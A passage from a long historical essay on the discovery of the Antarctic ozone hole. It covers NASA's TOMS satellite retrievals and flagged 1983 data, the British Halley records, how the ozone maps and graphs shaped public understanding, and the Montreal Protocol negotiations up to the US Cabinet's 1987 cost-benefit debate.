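Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole* reports a loss of about 30% in October, unexpected in its size, date, place and season. The drop at Argentine Islands, at 65° south, was smaller. That station lies near the edge of the polar vortex, where ozone can change by half from one day to the next as the edge moves, making a trend much harder to see. The observations were convincing, but the proposed chemistry was still a hypothesis.

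### How the satellite turned light into ozone values

The Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS) flew on Nimbus-7, a satellite that NASA launched in October 1978. It measured ultraviolet sunlight that the air, clouds and ground scatter back to space. Ozone absorbs some of this light on its way down and on its way back up, so when there is less ozone, more of it returns at the wavelengths ozone absorbs most. Like the Dobson, TOMS measured ozone by comparing strongly and weakly absorbed wavelengths.

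The calculation is less direct because the scattering happens at many heights. The brightness depends on both the amount of ozone in the column and its height, so quite different distributions can produce almost the same measurement. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, explain that such calculations are inherently unstable unless they start from profiles of ozone by height from other instruments. Both work at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which ran the satellite ozone programme. The method in use in 1984 had 21 standard profiles, with totals from 200 to 650 DU. Programmers calculated how bright the returning light should be for each profile. The computer then estimated total ozone by finding where each measurement fell among these values.

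If the true ozone value is 150 DU, the returning light is brighter than predicted for even the thinnest profile, at 200 DU. The program has no thinner profile to use for interpolation, so it flags the result as unreliable.

Goddard's remedy was to construct thinner profiles by extending the pattern of the two lowest. Going from the 250 DU profile to the 200 DU profile removes a certain amount of ozone at each height. Removing the same amount again gives a profile for 150 DU:

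- Ozone at each height = 2 × (amount in the 200 DU profile) − (amount in the 250 DU profile)
- Total = 2 × 200 − 250 = 150 DU

The program could now calculate how bright the light should be over such a column, find that it matched the measurement, and report 150 DU. But the invented profile had the wrong shape, as balloon measurements later showed. For illustration, if a layer held 75 DU in the 250 DU profile and 50 DU in the 200 DU profile, it would hold 25 DU in the new one. Real air in the hole may have almost no ozone left between 14 and 20 km. When Bhartia and McPeters compared Goddard's original map for 1 October 1983 with a recent map of the same day, the individual values differed but the pattern was similar.

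### The flagged readings of October 1983

NASA's software flagged the low ozone values but kept them, and the team at Goddard was investigating them in 1984. The popular story is wrong to say that the software deleted the values as impossible and that NASA discovered the hole only by going back to its data after the British paper. Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, admits to having repeatedly told much the same story himself.

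Within a year of launch, contamination of the optical surfaces had degraded the satellite's instruments, and an international panel judged them unfit to detect the small changes that the models predicted. Goddard found a correction for total ozone in about 1983. Computers were slow and there were no digital data links, so processing ran almost nine months behind the measurements. In mid-1984 the team reached the data for October 1983 and found that the program had flagged a large share of the Antarctic readings.

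The team first suspected a fault in the satellite, which was well past its design life of one year, but soon ruled that out. The normal next step was to compare its readings with those from a ground station. The South Pole had a trusted Dobson instrument, whose values were published in the "Red Book", the tables of a world data centre in Canada. The South Pole values for October 1983 were normal, about twice as high as the satellite's, but they were wrong, and the scientists responsible withdrew them in 1986. Halley's readings would have supported the satellite's, but the Survey did not send them to the data centre.

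The Goddard team had to wait for another Antarctic spring. In October 1984 the South Pole station sent its new readings directly, and they agreed with the satellite data. The team submitted its abstract in December.

Schmidt and Bhartia and McPeters agree on this outline but differ on several details:

| Point | Bhartia and McPeters | Schmidt |
|---|---|---|
| Processing of the October 1983 data | June 1984 | Began in August 1984 |
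| Values that the program flagged | Those far outside 200–650 DU | Those below 180 DU |
| South Pole readings for October 1983 | About twice the satellite values | About 300 DU |
| Reason for the South Pole error | Presumably a mistake by the operator | Someone read the wrong channels on the instrument |
| Low satellite values before 1983 | Around 200 DU, seen since 1970 | None below 200 DU |

Most of these discrepancies are easy to reconcile. The program may have defined "far outside" a range that ended at 200 DU as below 180 DU, and a value of 150 DU fails either test. Norton had arrived at a third date, July 1984, through research he mentions in the interview with Shanklin. The dispute over earlier low values is more interesting, because the figures Hartmann and colleagues later published do not quite fit either account. Those figures cover the band from 70° to 80° south and come from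 an instrument on Nimbus-4 up to 1972 and, from 1979, from SBUV, which flew with TOMS on Nimbus-7.

| October | Lowest value (DU) | Mean (DU) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 240 | 306 |
| 1971 | 249 | 334 |
| 1972 | 237 | 337 |
| 1979 | 235 | 333 |
| 1980 | 212 | 270 |
| 1981 | 206 | 266 |
| 1982 | 186 | 283 |
| 1983 | 166 | 245 |
| 1984 | 162 | 240 |

The lowest reading was already below 200 DU in 1982. In the early 1970s, October values in this band never came close to 200 DU, so any readings that low from those years must have come from another month or latitude, or an earlier version of the processing.

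The table also shows how little the flag could have revealed. Between 1979 and 1980 the October mean fell by 63 DU, almost a fifth, but every value stayed within the range of the standard profiles, so a program that checked each reading against fixed limits would pass them all. To notice the drop, someone had to compare one October with another, as Shanklin did with his graph paper, but Goddard had been told that its instruments were not stable enough to study trends. The flags multiplied only in 1983, when much of the ozone had already gone.

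Bhartia and McPeters write that the Goddard team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. In a British Library interview that a reader quotes beneath Schmidt's article, Farman said that NASA had been flagging about 70% of one October's data while nobody was looking, though it had at least not deleted them. Shanklin also thinks that NASA failed to look at what its quality control was rejecting. The December abstract settles the most important part of the dispute. NASA's team submitted it at about the time the British paper went to *Nature*, so the team cannot have learned of the loss from reading that paper. But the abstract does not show how quickly the team found or analysed the problem, and the only evidence for that comes from people who were defending their own team.

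### Letters and a poster

NASA could have learned of the Halley measurements more than a year earlier. On 10 October 1983 Shanklin wrote to Harry Bloxom at NASA's Wallops Island centre, reporting ozone values of around 200 DU. He asked whether satellite data confirmed them and whether the 1982 eruption of the Mexican volcano El Chichón might be responsible. Harvey Needleman, who ran the balloon projects at Wallops, replied on 29 November that he had passed the letter to Alfred Holland, who worked on ozone. Wallops measured ozone from the ground and with balloons and rockets, but Goddard managed the satellites, and there is no record that Holland contacted anyone at Goddard.

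Bhartia and McPeters correctly point out that Goddard could not have answered the letter in 1983, because the October data were still unprocessed. But this understates the letter's value. In the summer of 1984, the Goddard team had satellite data that contradicted the readings from the South Pole station. A second station reporting 200 DU would have given the team good reason to doubt the South Pole readings, and might have spared it the wait until October.

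Commenting on Schmidt's article in 2018, Shanklin said that British stations in Antarctica were already making extra measurements when the satellite passed over, and that the Survey was sending them to NASA by telex to help check its data. He recalled writing to that NASA group as well and getting no reply, though his memory is the only evidence for this second letter. If he is right, NASA was receiving British Antarctic readings all along, but neither group used this channel to investigate the ozone loss. Shanklin thinks it was lucky that nobody replied, since an alert reader at NASA might have published first.

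Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese scientist, was the first to report low values. He measured ozone at Syowa, a station on the Antarctic coast at 69° south, from February 1982 to January 1983, and presented unusually low spring readings on a poster at a conference in Greece in 1984. Martin Heimann, another reader who commented on Schmidt's article, says people at the conference told Chubachi to check his calibration. The results appeared in a Japanese institute's journal in December 1984 and then in the conference proceedings, but few people noticed them.

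Obscure publication was only part of the reason. Chubachi reported on a single year, 1982, and proposed no convincing mechanism. That year also made a decline harder to see, because the October mean in the satellite data was higher than in 1980 or 1981. Syowa had a longer series of Dobson readings, but when Shanklin checked the Red Book for declines at other stations, he found the evidence patchy and much less conclusive than at Halley. Anyone at the conference who suspected a faulty instrument was making a reasonable guess, as Goddard did about its satellite.

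### Why both records were needed

In August 1985, three months after the British paper, Pawan Bhartia presented the satellite results at a conference in Prague. He showed a TOMS map for 1 October 1983, along with ozone profiles and the seasonal cycle from SBUV. The satellite data confirmed the decline at Halley by a different method and showed that the loss covered an area the size of the continent.

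A single station could not have shown this. Here are the October averages from TOMS for selected latitudes, as Hartmann and colleagues give them, with the percentages calculated from their figures:

| Latitude | 1979 (DU) | 1984 (DU) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80° south | 319 | 225 | −29% |
| 70° south | 378 | 290 | −23% |
| 60° south | 421 | 365 | −13% |
| 50° south | 401 | 375 | −6% |
| 40° south | 367 | 349 | −5% |

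TOMS drifted against the ground instruments by about 0.4% a year, which accounts for perhaps 2 percentage points of each figure. The drift makes the small changes at 40° and 50° doubtful but has little effect on the larger ones near the pole.

Satellite maps also showed why some ground stations had recorded nothing unusual. Macquarie Island, between Australia and Antarctica, showed little or no trend because the ring of high ozone around the hole was weakening but also rotating towards the island, and the two effects roughly cancelled there. If the Survey's only long record had come from Macquarie Island, it would have missed the ozone loss. Even the South Pole was a poor site, because the Sun rises too late in spring for good measurements while the hole is deepest.

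The Halley record included years before 1978, when NASA's continuous satellite record began. Some scientists favoured a solar explanation for the decline, since the Sun's activity rises and falls over about 11 years. The satellite data alone could not rule this out because they covered only about half a cycle. The Halley record spanned more than two cycles without an earlier fall of this kind, which in Shanklin's view should have ruled the idea out at once. The older values also showed how much ozone was normal, so scientists could recognise 200 DU in October as a decline rather than just an odd reading from a place with few earlier measurements.

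The agreement between the Halley and Nimbus-7 measurements was persuasive because they were unlikely to be wrong in the same way. A fault in the Halley hut or contamination on the satellite would have affected only one of them. Independence did not protect against errors in the reference readings, however, and one bad set from the South Pole had delayed a correct satellite result for several months. Schmidt blames poor communication between isolated groups more than excessive faith in algorithms. The evidence mostly supports him, although better communication alone would not have made anyone plot the satellite data for 1979 to 1982.

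Halley has become harder to staff, and since 2017 it has mostly operated only in summer. The British Antarctic Survey's *Antarctic Situation at 2023 June 23* (2023) lists long gaps in the manual readings, some of them filled with satellite data. An automated Dobson now takes many of the measurements, but the Survey warns that the instrument's errors are probably larger because nobody has yet calibrated it under low ozone.

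## How the measurements became a picture and reached the public

The ozone loss over Halley first appeared in print in May 1985, as a few small graphs in a four-page letter to *Nature*. Few newspapers reported it. In November the *New York Times* printed a satellite map of the same loss, and by the spring of 1987 American, French and Swiss television had covered the subject. Both groups of scientists had designed their images to persuade, but readers needed more knowledge to see the loss in the graphs than in the map.

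### The British graphs

Farman wanted the graphs to be convincing with almost no explanation. The historian Sebastian Grevsmühl quotes him in *A visual history of the ozone hole* (2017) as saying that even a lay observer should find it "perfectly obvious what's going on".

The first figure shows the mean ozone at Halley from 1957 to 1984, with each October in the upper plot and each February in the lower one. Only the October values fall steeply, which shows that the loss occurs in spring. Shanklin's early draft had a much wider axis for the years, which made the decline look gentler. Halving the width of that axis doubles the slope of every line without changing the values. Grevsmühl sees the narrower axis as dramatisation, though the team also had to fit its figures into a short letter.

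The October plot also shows the concentrations of CFC-11 and CFC-12 on an inverted scale, so their dots move down the page alongside the ozone values as the CFCs increase. This makes the match easy to see, but the match is weak evidence that CFCs caused the ozone loss, because anyone drawing such a graph can choose the second scale to make almost any steady rise line up with almost any steady fall. The February plot even counts against the simplest reading, that ozone falls whenever CFCs are abundant, because CFCs were just as abundant in February, when ozone had not collapsed. Farman's group had to invoke the extreme cold of the Antarctic spring to explain the difference.

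The second figure follows ozone through the observing season, using a method Farman said he invented for this paper. Thin lines mark the highest, mean and lowest values from 1957 to 1973, showing the range of ozone at Halley in those years, which he called an envelope. A thick line gives the mean for 1980 to 1984, and crosses give the daily readings for October 1984. In October the recent values lie well below the envelope, so a reader can see without statistics that ozone was now lower than anything in the 17 years of the baseline. The figure leaves out 1974 to 1979, when the decline may have begun. This keeps any early decline out of the baseline, but only the first figure gives any idea of when the fall started.

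Grevsmühl finds that scientists reacted promptly to the British graphs but the press hardly reacted at all. The graphs became famous much later, through anniversary articles and after Farman's death. He attributes the weak press response partly to the graphs showing the sky over only one research station. Timing probably mattered as well. Pawan Bhartia, who presented NASA's first map, recalls in Hansen's *Discovering the ozone hole* (2012) that people did not know what to make of the British report and wondered why the satellites had not confirmed it. Journalists had one group's surprising result in May but results from two groups and a map by November, so the difference in coverage does not reflect only the difference between the images.

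### The design of the satellite map

Goddard's map for 1 October 1983 combined about 140,000 TOMS readings, roughly one day's measurements, into a view of the Southern Hemisphere, whereas the British plot had shown only one number for each October.

The map is centred on the South Pole. A rectangular world map stretches Antarctica into a strip along the bottom edge, where the same low values would look like a band. Seen from above the pole, they form a round patch with higher values on every side. The polar vortex really is roughly circular, so the shape is not an artefact of the projection. But part of the contrast between the low centre and the higher ring was normal, so a map of a single day could not show how much had changed. In the October averages from TOMS, ozone at 80° south was already 102 DU lower than at 60° south in 1979, and by 1984 the difference had grown to 140 DU.

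Bhartia dealt with this by showing two maps for 3 October, four years apart. Bhartia and McPeters describe a large decrease in ozone over Antarctica from the first map to the second, and no discernible change at lower latitudes. The two maps showed the change across a whole region, as the British envelope had for one station. Between the maps for 1 and 3 October 1983, the depleted area also turned and spread as far as the tip of South America.

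Goddard's scientists drew contour lines on the map, joining places with equal amounts of ozone. Ozone varies continuously, but contour lines divide it into bands, and the mapmakers choose where each band begins. The 220 DU convention for the edge of the hole is a similar choice. It puts a place at 219 DU inside the hole and one at 221 DU outside, though the difference has no physical significance. The convention also affects the date given for the hole's beginning. NOAA dates the large depleted region around the South Pole to the early 1980s, but NASA Earth Observatory gives a minimum of 194 DU for 30 September 1979, when the low values were confined to a fairly small area around the Antarctic Peninsula and the Weddell Sea. By the 220 DU convention, that was already a small hole, six years before anyone used the word in public.

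The colours were also a free choice, because ozone in the stratosphere has no visible colour to copy. Goddard's false-colour map first used light blue for high ozone and yellow and red for severe loss, so the damage had the colours of heat and warning signs. Modern maps use red and pink for high ozone and blue and purple for the hole. The reversal came early, at least in films. *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* (2023), a study of the maps' circulation, finds that Goddard used two colour schemes for its time-lapse films between 1985 and 1987, and that both reserved blue and violet for the lowest values. Dark blue probably suggests depth to many viewers, as it does on a sea chart, so it fits the idea of a hole better than red does. But red, the colour of danger, then marks the places with the most ozone, which can mislead anyone who doesn't read the key.

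Played in sequence, the daily maps became a film in which the hole appears, rotates, spreads and closes. CNRS's *The Ozone Hole of the Southern Hemisphere in 1987* (1989) runs from 1 August to 31 December and shows the hole for about five weeks of that period. Goddard issued a 40-minute video atlas covering 1978 to 1988. The films showed that the hole is seasonal, whereas a still map can make it look permanent. They also made the season's ozone loss look like an event happening in front of the viewer. Grevsmühl points out that the smooth motion implies continuous measurement in time and space, whereas each frame combines separate readings from a single day.

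### The word "hole" and the route to the New York Times

Accounts differ on who first called the loss a hole. Gavin Schmidt credits Sherwood Rowland, one of the two chemists behind the 1974 warning, with coining the term some months before it appeared in the *New York Times*, which Schmidt considers its first public use. Farman recalled that the name came out of a NASA press release about the reworked satellite data. He presumed that someone had told reporters the map looked like a hole, and he thought the term had appeared in the *Washington Post*. NOAA names nobody and traces the term to how the low values looked in satellite images. Farman and NOAA agree that the word described the map, since the British graphs showed a falling line that would not have suggested a hole.

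Bhartia showed the map in Prague in August 1985. He told Hansen that "all hell broke loose, particularly in the media", but the press took longer than that suggests. A few days after Prague, leading ozone scientists met in Salzburg at a conference that Donald Heath of NASA had begun organising the year before. Rowland had helped to publicise a calculation through a press conference in 1974, and this time he had a picture. According to Bhartia and McPeters, he borrowed it from Heath and passed it to the *New York Times*. The newspaper printed it on 7 November, more than two months after Prague.

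The article, by Walter Sullivan, ran on page B21 under the headline "Low Ozone Level Found Above Antarctica". Sullivan was a distinguished science reporter known for covering the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, the research programme that also led to the long Halley record. Schmidt notes that the printed map was for a slightly different day from the one Bhartia and McPeters reproduce as the first image. It may have been the map for 3 October, which Bhartia had also shown in Prague.

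The newspaper simplified the contours and showed a black patch over Antarctica, without the false colours that later made the maps famous. The polar view and the contour lines were enough to make the area look like a hole, and the black made it look emptier than it did in Goddard's version. The article was cautious about the cause, which was still in dispute. The word "hole" had moved into the headline by the following summer, when the newspaper ran "Hole in ozone over South Pole worries scientists" on 29 July 1986.

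In an earlier essay, *The Creation of Global Imaginaries*, Grevsmühl argues that contour maps and the new metaphor of an "ozone hole" together turned a local loss into a global risk. The metaphor certainly spread further than the data. People could repeat it without having seen a map, and no phrase from the *Nature* letter was nearly as easy to pass on.

### Magazines and television, 1985–1987

NASA's images carry no copyright restrictions, so any editor could use them. The dates below for the *New York Times* and for French and Swiss television come from *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy*. Those for CBS come from the podcast Distillations, those for *Time* from *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, and those for *Der Spiegel* from Schröder's *How is the hole in the ozone layer?*

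| Date | Outlet | Item |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 1985 | *New York Times* | First newspaper map |
| 29 July 1986 | *New York Times* | Illustrated article on the "hole in ozone" |
| 15 August 1986 | CBS, United States | Evening news item on the ozone layer |
| 20 October 1986 | CBS, United States | Evening news item on ozone depletion |
| 21–22 October 1986 | TF1, Antenne 2 and TéléRéunion, France | News items on the hole |
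| 5 December 1986 | Antenne 2, France | News item with NASA's animation |
| 13 March 1987 | SRF, Switzerland | Science programme |
| 28 April 1987 | Antenne 2, France | Item in the programme *C'est la vie* |
| 16 September 1987 | | Governments agree the Montreal Protocol |
| 17 September 1987 | TF1 and Antenne 2, France | News items |
| 1 October 1987 | La 5, France | News item with NASA's animation |
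| 19 October 1987 | *Time* | Cover on climate change and the ozone hole |
| Late November 1987 | *Der Spiegel*, West Germany | "The Ozone Hole" cover |
| 2 December 1987 | TF1, France | News item |

The list is a sample and doesn't measure how many people watched, but five of its television items fall within three days in October 1986. On 21 October the Antenne 2 newsreader described a hole as large as Europe and reported that the American chemist Susan Solomon had said by telephone that she was very worried by the lack of an explanation. NASA's films gave broadcasters something to show with her statement.

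Broadcasters also added to the material NASA had supplied. French programmes showed the animation next to photographs of the whole Earth from space, which made a loss over one uninhabited continent look like damage to the planet. The same Antenne 2 bulletin included a drawing of a hole over the Arctic, where no comparable one existed. The Swiss archive lists its programme under a title meaning "Ozone hole over Switzerland". Bhartia puts the largest loss in the middle latitudes at about 5% between 1970 and 1990, far too little to count as a hole. At the end of 1984, about a third of French households had no colour television, and false colours are much harder to tell apart in black and white.

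Several of the best-known magazine images came too late to have influenced the treaty. *Time*'s cover appeared a month after it. Schröder writes that Germans first truly grasped the danger with the *Spiegel* cover, which would be more than two months after the agreement. Grevsmühl, however, dates a *Spiegel* cover on the hole to August 1987 and finds the subject in the magazine's environmental scare stories from 1986. Either there were two covers or one of the dates is wrong.

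Coverage also varied between countries that had access to the same pictures. *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* cites counts by the sociologist Reiner Grundmann, who found that the main American newspapers published many more articles on CFCs and ozone than the German ones from 1974 to 1977, and that the gap was even wider from 1986 to 1990. If the map had been enough to make ozone a major story, the gap should have narrowed. American readers had already been through the argument over spray cans, so their newspapers could present the map as part of a continuing story.

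### What people understood

In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, Sheldon Ungar (2000) asks why the public gained some understanding of the ozone hole but not of climate change. He assumes that most people know little science and argues that they learned about ozone for two reasons. The subject came with a "bridging metaphor", a familiar idea that made the science easy to think about. It also seemed to pose an immediate, concrete risk relevant to everyday life, which he calls a "hot crisis".

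The metaphor was a damaged shield. The New American's *Ozone Hole Again in the News but Minus the Alarmism* quotes and criticises a passage in which Ungar compares the ozone layer to the shields on the Starship Enterprise, with lethal rays coming through the gap. A shield shouldn't have a hole in it, so the word "hole" already implies that something is wrong, whereas "greenhouse effect" sounds natural and even pleasant.

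This is a plausible account of why the phrase caught on, but comparing two problems cannot isolate the effect of a metaphor. Ozone and climate differed in many other ways, including ozone loss's direct link to skin cancer and the small number of companies that made the chemicals responsible. The argument about the word also doesn't account for the spray-can campaign, because American consumers began giving up CFC aerosols in 1975, ten years before anyone spoke of a hole. That episode fits the idea of everyday relevance much better, since people used the sprays at home.

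Surveys suggest that the phrase spread widely but the science behind it did not. Reason cited a poll in 1992 in which 94% of Americans had heard that the ozone layer was thinning. Having heard of the problem doesn't mean they understood it, and by then it had been in the news for years. *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* (Meira Cartea, 2016) reports that eight in ten people in Spain consider the hole the key physical cause of climate change. The metaphor made ozone depletion easy to grasp, but it also led people to a wrong explanation of climate change, in which the hole lets in more sunlight and warms the Earth.

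Teaching material from the Open University reports that many people name the ozone hole as a cause of climate change, although media coverage did not make that claim. Only 55% of the news stories it describes mentioned causes of climate change, and they rarely explained the greenhouse effect. Coverage like *Time*'s cover, which put the two problems side by side, left readers to work out the connection themselves.

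In an editorial titled *Wolf!*, the oceanographer David Brooks complained that the public seemed to discount the hole. He wrote that some people asked why halved ozone over Antarctica mattered when Los Angeles had suffered from too much ozone for years. Others observed that even under pessimistic forecasts, ultraviolet light at high latitudes would rise only to about the level already normal at the equator. Brooks was giving his impressions, not survey results, but the first question shows how the word "ozone" could confuse people even when "hole" did not. None of this research compares people who had seen the maps with people who had only heard the phrase "ozone hole", so it cannot separate the effect of the picture from the effect of the phrase or of years of news coverage.

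### What the maps left out

The image that reached a mass audience showed how much ozone there was but contained no evidence about why levels were low. Bhartia nevertheless told Hansen that people only had to look at a picture "to physically see atmospheric chemistry". In 1985 some scientists thought that air poor in ozone was rising from below, and others suspected the solar cycle. Either process, if strong enough, could have left a similar patch on the map. Unlike the image, the British graph included CFCs, though it could not show that they were responsible.

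The word "hole" also suggested that the ozone was gone rather than thinned. The lowest reading between 70° and 80° south in October 1983 was 166 DU, nearly half the normal 350 DU, but the newspaper's map showed that area in black. Later balloon flights found almost no ozone in one band of altitude, so the word was nearly accurate for that layer, though never for the whole column. Sceptics could correctly point out that there was no literal hole, then imply that there was little to worry about.

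Grevsmühl's main criticism is that NASA's images did not show who was responsible for the damage. None of them included the pollutants or the places that released them, which were very unevenly distributed. A viewer saw damage over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives, and no sign of the factories and consumers of the Northern Hemisphere. Grevsmühl borrows the geographer Mike Hulme's remark that a view from everywhere is not a view from everyone. Few countries could make such maps. PRIO's *Making the Invisible Visible* traces satellite observation of the environment to Cold War military interest in the Earth sciences. The countries with that technology were also among the large users of CFCs.

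The criticism accurately describes the maps, but TOMS measured ozone and could not have mapped emissions. Someone could have drawn a second map from governments' and companies' production figures, with the Northern Hemisphere's industrial countries in the darkest colour. Some illustrators showed a source of the emissions. The *Spiegel* cover had a black hole in a blue sky and a giant spray can, which identified a product but not the companies or countries that made it.

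## How the Montreal Protocol was negotiated

Governments negotiating the protocol argued mainly about who made and used CFCs, which the ozone maps did not show. Their resolution at Vienna in March 1985 had set 1987 as the target for a protocol. Formal talks resumed in December 1986, after two workshops, and ended on 16 September 1987.

### Two camps before the talks

The opposing camps formed before news of the ozone hole broke. *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019) describes how Canada, Norway, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland set up the Toronto Group in 1983 to press for cuts in CFC emissions, and how the United States joined late that year. The group favoured limits on CFC spray cans. In late 1984 the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, proposed a ban on new production capacity instead.

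Each side had proposed a rule that would require little change on its own part. Most of the Toronto Group had already restricted aerosols. European manufacturers had spare capacity, so they could have kept raising output under a ban on new plants, while countries without spare capacity could not. The Toronto Group then offered to combine the two rules, which would have required everyone to do something new. The EC, the Soviet Union and Japan rejected the offer.

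The first workshop, in May 1986, covered trends in CFC production, the effects of existing controls and possible alternatives. Participants could not agree on how fast production would grow and settled on a range of 0 to 5% a year. At 5%, output doubles in about 14 years, so forecasts of ozone loss depended heavily on a guess about production growth as well as on chemistry. The second workshop, in September, compared ways of regulating CFCs by their cost, fairness, environmental effect and ease of enforcement. Militello thinks the two meetings strongly influenced the treaty.

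### Why American industry changed its position

In the same month, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy announced that it would accept international controls. The Alliance was a coalition of about 500 American producers and users of CFCs, formed in 1980 to lobby against regulation. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, told the Senate long afterwards that the companies had recognised a growing scientific consensus (Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). Militello adds that they were also motivated by bad publicity and by the expectation that an international agreement would be milder than domestic law.

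American law made the second of these a strong motive. The Natural Resources Defense Council, which had petitioned against spray cans in 1974, had sued the EPA. A court order now required the agency to publish a proposed decision on further CFC controls by 1 December 1987, according to the Cabinet papers in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987). The Clean Air Act also allowed the EPA to act without proof that a chemical damaged ozone, as long as people could reasonably expect it to do so and to endanger health or welfare.

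In 1986, American companies faced a choice between international controls and controls that applied only to them. The United States accounted for 27% of world CFC use, so acting alone would have burdened its manufacturers without doing much for the ozone layer. Science mattered too, but the Alliance changed its position while the cause of the Antarctic hole was still unsettled.

Whether substitutes were ready was a separate dispute. European governments and companies maintained that alternatives did not exist or would cost too much. DuPont estimated that it would need five to six years to bring substitutes to market, not counting the time customers would take to switch, and that they would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. The Cabinet's background paper put the wait at five to ten years, probably closer to ten, for several reasons:

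- The known ways of making substitutes had low yields and produced a lot of waste, some of it toxic.
- Safety tests took three to four years, and manufacturers would probably not start them until they had settled on a production process.
- Customers would want to test the new chemicals in their own products, and some would have to redesign them.
- Producers still had to design and build full-scale plants.

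Candidate substitutes existed, but no industry was making them in quantity. Negotiators had to decide how strict a treaty must be before anyone would build the plants. According to one industry estimate, a freeze alone would double or triple the price of CFCs within three years, which would make substitutes attractive. The EPA disagreed because it had found that users could eliminate about 30% of American consumption, weighted by damage to ozone, for less than 15 cents a kilogram. These cheap reductions would hold the price down, and the agency thought only a cut of 50% or more would bring in new chemicals. If the EPA was right, a treaty that stopped at a 20% cut would lead to little more than better recycling.

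Competition between companies sharpened the disagreement. In an oral history for ADST, an association that interviews former diplomats, Robert Reinstein recalls that DuPont was working on substitutes while Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the main British producer, did not yet have any. Reinstein was an American trade official who negotiated the treaty's control article. Benedick, who is harsher about the Europeans, says the EC took its arguments largely from ICI, Atochem of France and Hoechst of Germany, and that his delegation came across an official EC instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. Both men represented the United States, but Reinstein also blames a personal feud between Benedick and Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the EC's top environmental official.

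### Three sessions, December 1986 to April 1987

The first session met in Geneva from 1 to 5 December 1986. Twenty-five governments came, fewer than half the number UNEP had expected. China, India, Kenya and Nigeria were among those absent. UNEP's deputy director mentioned the Antarctic hole in his opening speech, but the delegates argued about chemicals, dates and percentages.

The Americans wanted a freeze on the main CFCs and on the halons used in fire extinguishers, followed by staged cuts of up to 95%. Canada and the Nordic countries broadly agreed. The EC, Japan and the Soviet Union wanted to cover only CFC-11 and CFC-12. Within the EC, the main opponents of controls were Britain, France and Italy, which were large producers and exporters. British ministers were still pointing to the EC's earlier measures in March 1987, when William Waldegrave told Parliament that EC members had agreed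 precautionary limits in 1980 (Hansard (1987)).

Few developing countries took part, and governments disagreed about how to treat them. *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients* (U.S. Embassy in France, 1986), the American delegation's report, describes a Soviet proposal to exempt developing countries completely. Canada preferred to exempt any country that used less than the world average of 0.16 kg per person. Argentina argued that the polluter should pay. An Indian diplomat made the same argument to Benedick: "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution."

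The session ended with a dispute about when to hold the next one. It was due in February, but the EC, with Japanese support, asked to postpone it until April, and the Soviet Union wanted to wait for a UNEP meeting in June. With a treaty conference planned for September, either delay would have left little time to agree on strict terms. The delegates referred the question to UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, and the next session went ahead in Vienna in February.

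It produced no agreement on which chemicals to control, how much to cut or when. The next month, the Los Angeles Times editorial *Risking the Health of Billions* reported that the EC was divided, with West Germany expected to ratify the Vienna Convention soon. The EC negotiated as a bloc, so the British position would be harder to hold if the Germans abandoned it.

Tolba personally took charge at the third session, in Geneva at the end of April. According to a State Department memo published by the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified American documents, he formed a small group of the heads of the delegations from the United States, Canada, Norway, the Soviet Union, Japan, Britain, Denmark, Belgium and the European Commission. Their draft, known as the chairman's text, contained a freeze at 1986 levels, an automatic cut of 20% and a further cut of 30%. It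 was not binding, but opponents of controls had helped to write a timetable.

The group left two versions of the 30% cut in brackets. The first would take effect six years after the treaty came into force if a majority of members voted for it, and the second after eight years unless two-thirds voted against it. The voting rule mattered more than the date, because a deadlock would stop the cut under the six-year version but let it go ahead under the eight-year version.

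### The economists' hundred to one

By then some of President Reagan's Cabinet thought the treaty text went too far. The argument took place in the Domestic Policy Council, a Cabinet committee chaired by Attorney General Edwin Meese. The State Department and the EPA wanted a strong treaty. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the opposition, with support from officials in the Commerce Department, the White House science office and elsewhere.

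Hodel mainly argued that many producing countries might stay out, that all countries should bear the same costs, and that nobody knew whether the alternatives would be safe or affordable. He wanted to wait until scientists agreed. The official background paper for the Council's meeting on 20 May gave him some support. According to the paper, dozens of ground stations showed no trend in ozone since 1960. Satellite data did show a decline, but instrument drift, a volcanic eruption or changes in the Sun might explain it. The paper also stated that no one had established the cause of the Antarctic hole.

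The EPA's case rested on its risk assessment, which combined forecasts of ozone loss with estimates of how many skin cancers the extra ultraviolet light would cause. Economists on the President's Council of Economic Advisers, who had started out sceptical of regulation, put a value on the results. One of the Council's three members, Moore (1987), in *Ozone Background Paper*, gave these figures for the United States alone:

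| Step | Skin-cancer deaths avoided | Benefit, in 1987 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze and 20% cut | 992,900 | $1,328 billion |
| Further 30% cut | 78,700 | $106 billion |

The deaths are those among people alive in 1987 or born by 2075. Dividing the benefit by the number of deaths gives about $1.3 million for each, after the economists had discounted future values. They put the total cost of the freeze and the 20% cut at no more than $13 billion:

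$1,328 billion ÷ $13 billion ≈ 102

Moore rounded this to a ratio of about 100 to 1. He gave no figure for the further 30% cut, saying only that the ratio would be much smaller but that the cut still appeared justified.

He called the benefits a lower bound because they left out non-fatal cancers, cataracts and everything unrelated to health, such as crop damage. But the assumptions that the ozone models were correct and that people would never change their habits in the sun pushed the estimate up. So did the assumption, acknowledged in the economists' own talking points, that there would be no breakthrough in treating cancer. Even if the true benefit were a tenth of the estimate, it would still be about ten times the cost.

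The table also shows that the most disputed part of the treaty contributed only about 7% of the deaths avoided. On these figures, a government interested only in skin cancer could have settled for a freeze and a 20% cut. The stronger argument for the additional 30% cut was the EPA's claim about substitutes, which the calculation did not cover.

### Hats, sunglasses and Reagan's decision

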